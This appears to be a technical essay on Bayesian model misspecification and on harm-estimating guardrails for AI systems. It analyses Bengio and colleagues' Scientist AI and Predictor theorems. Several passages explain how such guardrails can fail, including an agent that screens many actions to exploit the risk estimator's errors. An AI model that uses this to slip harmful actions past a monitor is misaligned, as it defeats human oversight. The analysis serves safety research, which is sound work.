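The catch-all reserves probability for a new model but doesn't indicate when one is needed. In *Bayesian learning*, de Heide (2021) cites Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, among others, for the point that standard Bayesian inference has no way to expand the model when the data show that this is needed. If updating can only shift probability among the listed models, the reason to change the list has to come from separately comparing the models with the data.

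Posterior predictive checks, which Nold and colleagues recommend after stacking, are one such comparison. The inspector's five positives would fail one, because a careless kitchen rarely produces them. But the usual check fits and tests the model on the same data. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes the p-values conservative, so the check misses some bad models. Simulation or testing on held-out data can correct for this, though both can take a lot of computation.

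The choice of feature to check matters as much. A model that treats actions as independent and learns the rate of harm from the data would pass a check on the number of harms almost whatever the data were, because its rate is fitted to that number. For example, after 2 harms in 100 actions, with every rate equally plausible beforehand, it gives a 69% probability to at least 2 harms in another 100. If harms come in batches, a check for clustering would reveal the fault, but only an analyst who had thought of clustering would run it.

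### Comparing two posteriors

Liu and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require the analyst to choose a feature or write down a rival model. It compares the ordinary posterior with the predictively oriented one, which can stay wide when the model is wrong. For a model with parameters $\theta$, prior $Q_0$, and outcomes $y_i$ observed in situations $x_i$, the predictively oriented posterior is the distribution $Q$ that minimises

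$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \int p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\,dQ(\theta) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q_0)$$

The ordinary posterior minimises the same expression with the logarithm inside the integral. If the model is true, both should lead to the same predictions as data accumulate, so a lasting gap between them is a sign of misspecification.

The same idea applies to a list of hypotheses. BMA eventually gives A a weight of 1, while stacking gives it 0.86, and this gap is evidence that neither A nor B is true.

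To turn this into a test, Liu and colleagues measure the distance between the two sets of predictions:

$$T = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MMD}^2\bigl(P_{\text{PrO}}(\cdot \mid x_i),\, P_{\text{Bayes}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\bigr)$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions. To estimate how large $T$ would be by chance, the test simulates many data sets from the fitted model, recomputes both posteriors for each, and compares the observed $T$ with the simulated values. For models that are linear in their parameters, there is a proof that the false alarm rate approaches the intended level, under conditions on the prior and on how fast $T$ shrinks. The proof does not establish when the condition on $T$ holds.

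They tried the test on three small regression problems. In the first, the model was a straight line and the data came from a curve. In the second, the model had one fixed coefficient, but the real coefficient varied between observations. In the third, the model was an S-shaped curve and the data were scattered evenly over two squares. In all three, $T$ was far outside its usual range when the model was wrong. On the third problem, they also varied the sample size from 100 to 10,000. More data made detection easier, because the values $T$ takes by chance shrank while its value under the wrong model stayed about the same.

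A wrong model became harder to detect as its number of parameters grew. Liu and colleagues fitted sums of 5, 20 and 50 sine waves to data from $\sin(1/x)$, which oscillates too fast near zero for any of these sums to follow. The value of $T$ moved closer to its usual range as they added waves, although the test still rejected the model at 50. Adjusting the parameters of a flexible model can mask much of its error, and machine learning models usually have far more than 50 parameters.

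Liu and colleagues' largest example has 441 parameters, the speeds of seismic waves in the cells of a 21 × 21 grid. The data were 256 simulated travel times between 16 sensors. Repeating the analysis on many simulated data sets would have taken too much computation, so they compared the two posteriors by eye. The posteriors looked almost identical when the model had the right sensor positions and clearly different when it had the wrong ones. This is encouraging for a check that only doubles the computation, but the rates of false alarms and missed errors for a visual comparison are unknown.

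The method can also fail to detect a problem when all the models being compared understate the probability of harm. Suppose the analyst replaces B with a model that puts harm at 0.05%, minor faults at 9.95% and normal outcomes at 90%. No mixture of this model and A predicts data from C better than A alone. Both posteriors therefore concentrate on A, and comparing them reveals no problem, although the true probability of harm is twenty times A's figure. A check on the number of harms would eventually detect the error, so the new method is better as an addition to predictive checks than as a replacement.

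### Actions nobody has tried

Suppose a model passes every check on the trial data, and the AI system then proposes a kind of action that was not in the trial. Two versions of the model could agree about every kind of action in the trial but give the new kind different probabilities of harm, 0.1% in one and 50% in the other. Both versions assign the same probability to every recorded outcome, so their posterior odds stay at their prior odds and they pass or fail every predictive check together. The statistic $T$ cannot separate them either, because it averages only over the situations $x_i$ in the data. A larger trial of the same kinds of action would not show which version is right.

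A guardrail makes this gap permanent for the actions it blocks, because blocked actions produce no outcomes to check. The checks cover only actions whose estimated harm was low enough for the guardrail to allow them.

A failed check is therefore more useful than a passed one. If the models mispredict familiar actions, that is good reason for the guardrail to stop relying on them for unfamiliar ones too. If they pass, the analyst may reduce $\varepsilon u$ for actions like those in the trial, but should leave it unchanged for the rest. The retained-set guardrail would keep the more alarming version on the list, but this protects against the new action only if somebody has thought of that version.

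## Which framing fits an AI system that estimates harm

A guardrail can account for a danger only if one of its hypotheses describes that danger, so it matters who writes the hypotheses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a machine should write them. The proposed system, the Scientist AI, would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, and it is intended partly as a guardrail for other AI systems.

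It has two parts. The world model generates theories, which are accounts in natural or formal language of what causes what, and weights them by their posterior probability. The inference machine is a neural network that answers questions by averaging over those theories. For a guardrail, the question would be how likely an action is to cause harm.

In effect, this is BMA over an enormous list of theories. Bengio and colleagues consider averaging safer than ordinary training, in which a network may settle on one of several theories that explain the data equally well. If A and B are equally plausible, the average puts the probability of harm at 5%, while a network that settled on A would give 0.1%. A theory's prior falls exponentially with its length in bits. The list has to be expressive enough, which they write "can be achieved by not limiting the description length of theories".

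That is the long-term plan. By 2025, researchers had tried the inference methods it relies on only in narrow domains, with theories short enough for a small network to generate. The short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing frontier model to write explanatory hypotheses, so a language model would write the first lists.

### What the theorems assume and cover

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn the proposal into definitions and theorems in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their posterior ranges over causal models and over the truth of a countable set of statements, such as that it will rain in Montreal on a certain day. A causal model $W$ is a program that specifies each statement's causes and the mechanism that connects them to the statement. $P_0$ is the prior, $P_n$ is the posterior after $n$ records, and $P^*$ is the true distribution. The trained network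 $Q$, which they call the Predictor, approximates $P_n$.

Most text enters the data only as a record that somebody made a claim. If somebody writes on a web page that an action is safe, the system learns that they made this claim, and has to work out separately whether it is true.

Four of the paper's requirements concern what the models cover:

- "We require that $P_0(W=1) > 0$ for every $W \in \mathcal{W}$", where $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of all causal models.
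- "The class $\mathcal{W}^*$ of correct models is non-empty." A model is correct if "conditioning the prior on it yields $P^*$".
- "The dataset is informative about $P^*$." In the limit, the records must reveal as much about the causal models as everything observable could.
- For every future variable there is a past one such that "the causal mechanisms $f_y = f_{y'}$ are identical".

Together, the first two amount to realizability. Bengio and colleagues state the same condition in their earlier paper on harm bounds: "These bounds depend on the unknown true theory having nonzero prior weight."

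The guardrail in the 2026 paper works by comparison. If $H$ is the harm that the designers want to avoid, it computes

$$\ln \frac{Q(H \mid \text{release})}{1 - Q(H \mid \text{release})} \;-\; \ln \frac{Q(H \mid \text{withhold})}{1 - Q(H \mid \text{withhold})}$$

and withholds the output if this increase in log odds reaches a threshold. Suppose that the probability of harm is 0.05% if the guardrail blocks the action. Under A, allowing it raises the log odds by 0.7, and under C by 3.7. With a threshold of 1, a Predictor that believed A would allow the action and one that believed C would block it. The comparison assumes that withholding is the cautious option, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge is not always the case.

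Their main safety theorem concerns training. Call a Predictor dangerous if, with its guardrail in place, it would raise the log odds of $H$ over the whole deployment by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$. The theorem states that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

They group Predictors by training loss before training starts and define $R_{\text{shell}}$ as the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can increase that share. They expect both numbers to be small, because the harms they have in mind would require many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards them. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in $10^{20000}$ would make all 10,000.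 They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and neither constant can be computed directly in practice.

However, the theorem measures harm by $P_n$, and its proof never uses the requirement that a correct model exists. Suppose that C is missing from the prior and $P_n$ has converged on A. A Predictor that matches $P_n$ perfectly will then underestimate the harm of every action of this kind. These errors are fully coordinated, but the theorem doesn't count them because $P_n$ contains the same errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that whether $P_n$ captures the relevant hazards is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems".

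A limit result in the paper's appendix also assumes $a_H(P_n) \le A_{\text{safe}}$, meaning that a guardrail using the ideal posterior would keep the total added risk within $A_{\text{safe}}$. Checking each output separately doesn't guarantee this. If ten outputs each raised the log odds of harm by 0.5 and their effects added up, the probability of harm would rise from 0.05% to 6.9%, even though each output was below the threshold of 1. The assumption also concerns only the risk calculated from $P_n$, so it would not reveal a danger that $P_n$ doesn't capture.

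### Is the hypothesis space broad enough?

The best argument for M-closed starts with how little a prior over programs leaves out. If it allows programs of any length, it includes a description of any danger whose mechanism a program could simulate, even if nobody has thought of that danger. Bengio and colleagues appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, roughly the claim that a program can carry out any step-by-step procedure, and conclude that their language can express every known scientific model.

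But a class that can express every scientific model may still contain no model that is correct about everything. By their definition, a correct model has to reproduce $P^*$ exactly, and $P^*$ also covers which statements end up in the data. A model with perfect physics is therefore incorrect if it is slightly wrong about how often people report minor faults. The forum note's objection, that the harm bound has no approximate version for nearly correct models, applies here too. The earlier paper's remark about substituting the closest theories doesn't answer it, because that remark covers only consistency.

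Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge, citing Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's work on embedded agency, that it is hard to model a world that includes the Predictor itself. They treat each released prediction as an outside intervention and exclude models in which those predictions influence the training data. This deals with the circularity, but a Predictor still cannot hold a complete working copy of a world that contains it. That limit applies to any list of models that a real system works with. The ideal posterior could still include the true model, because it is a mathematical object that nothing has to run.

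Bengio and colleagues also call the choice of language an important question, and they leave open whether Bayesian inference is neutral enough between theories. Suppose that C takes 40 more bits to describe in one language than in another, while A takes the same number in both. C's prior is then about a trillion times lower in the first language than in the second. At 0.043 nats per observation, C needs about 650 extra observations to make up the difference, and about 13 of the actions observed would cause harm.

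No finite set of data could show that the truth is missing from a prior over all programs, because some program always fits the data. Realizability is therefore a reasonable idealisation for $P_n$, but it cannot be checked. A checkable list would have to be much smaller, and its breadth would no longer be a reason to think it contains the truth.

### A network that stands in for the posterior

The 2026 paper reads naturally as an M-complete problem. The designers believe $P_n$ but cannot use it, so they train $Q$ to take its place. The training objective is zero only when $Q$ equals $P_n$. The designers call a Predictor "honest" if it is faithful to $P_n$, and they allow that $P_n$ itself may be wrong if the model class, the data or the prior is bad. The 2025 proposal adds that the world model can generate synthetic training data, so computing power, rather than the supply of real data, limits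 how close the network gets to its target.

This resembles projection, where a fast surrogate learns from a slow belief model. In the running example, the analyst could run the simulation C in an hour and compare the results, but nobody can run $P_n$, which Bengio and colleagues call an idealised, intractable target. $P_n$ is M-complete by Le and Clarke's definition because people can conceive of it, but it fails the more practical test of whether anyone can compute with the fuller model, even slowly.

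A slower approximation could partly fill the gap. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can use a second component, the Explainer, which generates sets of statements that bear on the question. The Predictor then estimates how likely those statements are and averages over many such sets. Designers could let this run for an hour on a sample of test actions and compare the results with the quick answers to measure the error due to answering quickly. Both answers come from the same trained network, so the comparison would miss any error they share.

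A good average match is not enough for a guardrail either. Bengio and colleagues also study answers that are overconfident relative to $P_n$. At one setting, such an error is an estimated probability below 0.5% when $P_n$ gives more than 1%. This is almost exactly the mistake that would make the running example's guardrail allow a harmful action. They prove that the share of these errors among deployment questions goes to zero with training, assuming the Predictor converges to $P_n$ on those questions. They also require training to give questions about harm at least a minimum weight.

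But an AI agent doesn't have to propose actions at random. Suppose the Predictor makes this error on one possible action in 10,000. An agent that screens 100,000 actions and proposes the ones that pass will find about ten on which the Predictor makes the error. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and ask how to make sure that the agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

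Limited computing power can also change how much weight the system gives each theory. Bengio and colleagues give the example of quantum mechanics, which predicts the behaviour of molecules in principle. For large molecules the calculation takes too much computation, and a poor approximation makes the theory appear to fit the data badly. The system then gives more weight to chemistry, which is less general but needs less computation, and for still larger systems to biology. This is sensible for most purposes, but predicting a danger that arises from many interacting programs may require a theory that needs a lot of computation. The system could give that theory too little weight even though it is true. The network's actual target would then be a version of $P_n$ that gives more weight to theories that need less computation.

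### Can any list describe an open world?

The argument for M-open is that every finite theory of the world leaves something out. The people, companies and software affected by a guardrail react to it, and new technologies bring dangers that no existing theory covers. Bengio and colleagues, who made the proposal, concede part of this. They describe scientific knowledge as "limited to the best theories identified so far" and expect a full theory of the evidence to be too large for efficient calculation.

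The requirement that future events share mechanisms with past ones can be met by theories at the level of physics. The laws of physics stay the same, so a new technology is a new arrangement of old mechanisms, and a theory that includes those mechanisms could in principle predict it. But a real system only has enough compute for theories about things like markets, organisations and software, and at that level there can be mechanisms with no past counterpart. For example, when two kinds of AI agent first start trading with each other, no record of earlier trades shows how they will behave. The requirement therefore does more to justify the ideal posterior than the list of theories the system actually uses.

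The M-open argument also goes too far if it uses Le and Clarke's stricter definition, under which it makes no sense to speak of a true probability of harm and a guardrail has nothing to bound. Anyone who wants such a bound already assumes that a true distribution exists, so "M-open" here has Yao and colleagues' looser meaning.

Each framing describes a different part of the system. The ideal posterior is M-closed by assumption, and the network's relation to it is M-complete. A running guardrail has examined only a small part of the ideal list of theories, and that part is M-open unless there is good reason to think it includes the true theory. The guardrail's harm estimates depend on the theories it has examined, so M-open is the right default for safety decisions.

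### Missing from the prior, or only from the sample

A true model can be absent from the working list for two reasons. It may have a prior of zero, because the language cannot express it or the designers excluded it. Or it may have a positive prior, but the search has not found it. Either way, it has no weight in the system's estimates, which use only the models found so far.

Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter. Each place on the map is a theory, and its altitude is its probability. The searcher can measure the altitude only where they stand. They can guess from the shape of known mountains where others might be, but can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every place. To reduce the risk of missing one, Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system all existing human scientific theories, so that it at least doesn't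 overlook one that somebody has already proposed. They also suggest confidence intervals around the network's estimates, which help when the search has found a mountain but not its exact peak, although an interval based only on known mountains gives little information about an undiscovered one.

| The true model is missing from | Effect of more computing | Theorem on the harm bound | Bound that the guardrail computes |
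|---|---|---|---|
| The prior | None, as its posterior stays at zero | Does not apply | Can remain too low permanently |
| Only the sample | Can find it | Applies to the full retained set, which the system has not computed | Can be too low until the search finds it |

Until the search succeeds, the two cases can look the same, because the guardrail reports A's 0.1% in both if C is missing and B has dropped out. Searching for longer can show that the sample was incomplete, if it keeps finding theories that fit the data and predict a higher probability of harm. If it finds none, either explanation is still possible.

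The pessimistic bound requires a much more thorough search than averaging does. Suppose the system could draw theories at random in proportion to their exact posterior probabilities, which is better than any real search. After the history of 92 normal outcomes and 8 minor faults, C has a posterior of 3.9%, so ten draws miss it 67% of the time and 100 draws miss it 1.9% of the time. But the guardrail has to find every theory with a posterior down to the cut-off of 0.004. Finding one particular theory at that level with 95% probability takes about 750 draws, and halving the cut-off roughly doubles that number. Missing such a theory has little effect on the average unless the theory predicts a very high probability of harm, but that theory alone may determine the maximum.

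One remedy is to search for alarming theories on purpose. If the system draws theories in proportion to their posterior probability times their harm probability, C's share in this example rises from 3.9% to 45%, and ten draws miss it only about 0.3% of the time. Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar way to find a cautious theory, which is to train a network to sample theories and use optimisation methods to concentrate it on the best candidates. Searching this way only helps with theories that the prior already contains.

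The system can safely give full credit to a theory found late for predicting past data, because the theory's length fixed its prior before anyone saw those data. The newcomers that can keep an open-minded Bayesian from converging lack this advantage. A program that merely reproduces 100 past coin tosses needs roughly 100 bits to store them, which lowers its prior by a factor of about $2^{100}$ and cancels its advantage over the fair-coin hypothesis. The system could therefore use the two harms that had already occurred as evidence when evaluating C. This protection against theories that store the data depends on applying the length penalty strictly, which is harder when a language model writes the theories and nobody knows the shortest way to express them.

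### A weaker condition than realizability

In the story of the wise committee, the highest harm prediction is a safe bound because one member has the correct theory. But the argument doesn't use anything else about that member. Another member who is wrong about many things would do just as well, provided that they rate the harm of the proposed action at least as high as the truth does. For a finite retained set and an action $x$,

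$$h^*(x) \le \max_{M_k \text{ retained}} h_k(x) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad h_k(x) \ge h^*(x) \text{ for some retained } M_k$$

Suppose the list contains A, B and a new model E, which assigns 90% probability to normal outcomes, 7% to minor faults and 3% to harm. None of the three is true. E has a divergence of 0.003 nats from C, compared with 0.043 for A, so the posterior concentrates on E and the bound converges to 3%. The guardrail correctly blocks the action even though realizability fails.

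For a guarantee, the alarming model also has to stay in the retained set. The proof for the true model relied on the data coming from that model. A similar proof works for another model $M^\sharp$ if it never predicts the recorded data much worse than the truth does. Suppose that for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1, and for all data that might arise,

$$P(D_t \mid M^\sharp) \ge c\, P^*(D_t)$$

This means that $M^\sharp$ never falls more than $\ln(1/c)$ nats behind the truth in total log score. Let $P_{\mathrm{BMA}}(D_t)$ be the probability that the whole list gives to the data. The ratio $P_{\mathrm{BMA}}(D_t)/P^*(D_t)$ starts at one, and its expected next value never exceeds its present value, whether or not the truth is on the list. By Ville's inequality, it stays below $1/\delta$ at all times with probability at least $1 - \delta$. In that case,

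$$P(M^\sharp \mid D_t) = \frac{P(M^\sharp)\,P(D_t \mid M^\sharp)}{P_{\mathrm{BMA}}(D_t)} \;\ge\; c\,P(M^\sharp)\,\frac{P^*(D_t)}{P_{\mathrm{BMA}}(D_t)} \;\ge\; \delta\, c\, P(M^\sharp)$$

If the cut-off $\alpha$ is below $\delta\,c\,P(M^\sharp)$, the model stays in the set throughout with probability at least $1 - \delta$, and the harm bound holds for every action whose harm $M^\sharp$ does not understate. With $M^\sharp = M^*$ and $c = 1$, this is the original result. If $M^\sharp$ has a prior of 0.10 and $c$ is 0.8, then $\alpha$ must be below 0.004 for a 95% guarantee. Bengio and colleagues don't state this version, but their methods are enough to prove it.

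A decision about a single action needs even less. The guardrail only has to block the action when the true probability of harm is above its threshold, so in that case at least one retained model must also give a probability above the threshold. In the running example, any retained model that puts the probability of harm above 0.99% is enough, and B does so for as long as it stays in the set.

The weaker condition is easiest to meet when the data don't record the harm in question, as with a kind of action that nobody has tried. A model can then match the truth on everything recorded, with $c = 1$, while greatly overestimating the danger of the new action. Realizability would also require the model to be exactly right about the new action.

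It also makes the search easier. Suppose that 50 theories, each with a posterior of 0.1%, rate the harm at least as high as the correct theory does. A hundred random draws from the posterior have a 90% chance of missing any particular one of them, but only a 0.6% chance of missing all 50. If a danger can come about in many ways, the system may find a theory that predicts the danger long before it finds the correct theory.

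When the data do record harms, the condition is harder to maintain. A model that overstates the rate of harm predicts those records worse than the truth does, and over a long trial its total loss can exceed any fixed limit, which is why B is removed. A model like E lasts longer because its error is small. If C were also on the list, E would eventually drop out too, but C would be there to replace it. A list is dangerous when every model on it that fits the data well understates the harm.

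Unlike a true model, which is right about every action, an alarming substitute may predict enough harm for one action and too little for another. Someone therefore has to argue separately for each kind of action that the substitute predicts enough harm. An agent that looks for loopholes will look for the kinds of action where this argument is weakest. Adding a model that predicts disaster for every action would satisfy the condition everywhere, but the guardrail would then block everything, as it does with a large catch-all. To limit such overcaution, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

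In a closely related open problem, they would like bounds that need only partial theories, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong before taking a risk. This could remove the need for prior weight on a single model that is right about everything. The condition above partly removes that need, since $M^\sharp$ may be wrong about whatever the data don't record. But $M^\sharp$ must still give a probability to every record, while a story about how a file deletion could destroy a backup gives no probability to most of the data. To weigh such a story against complete theories, the system would need a rule for assigning the missing probabilities.

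The Explainer in the 2026 design already works with partial explanations, because it considers only a few relevant statements for each question. But the safety theorem in that paper bounds harm as calculated with $P_n$, so it doesn't supply the missing bound on the true probability. For now, the weaker condition is most useful as a guide for testing. Reviewers can take one kind of action at a time and look for a plausible danger that every retained model understates, instead of asking whether a list contains the truth.

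### What a guardrail could honestly print

A bare figure such as "probability of harm: 2%" hides which assumption it depends on. In the running example, an honest message under each framing would be:

- **M-closed:** "With at least 95% probability, the chance of harm never exceeds the printed bound at any point in the trial, and that bound is now 2%, provided that the true model is on the list with a prior above 8%."
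- **M-complete:** "A fast approximation of the reference model puts the probability of harm at 1.5%, which is within half a percentage point of that model's own figure and no more reliable than the model itself."
- **M-open:** "Of the models found so far that still fit the data, the most pessimistic puts the probability of harm at 0.1%, and this figure leaves out any danger that those models understate or omit."
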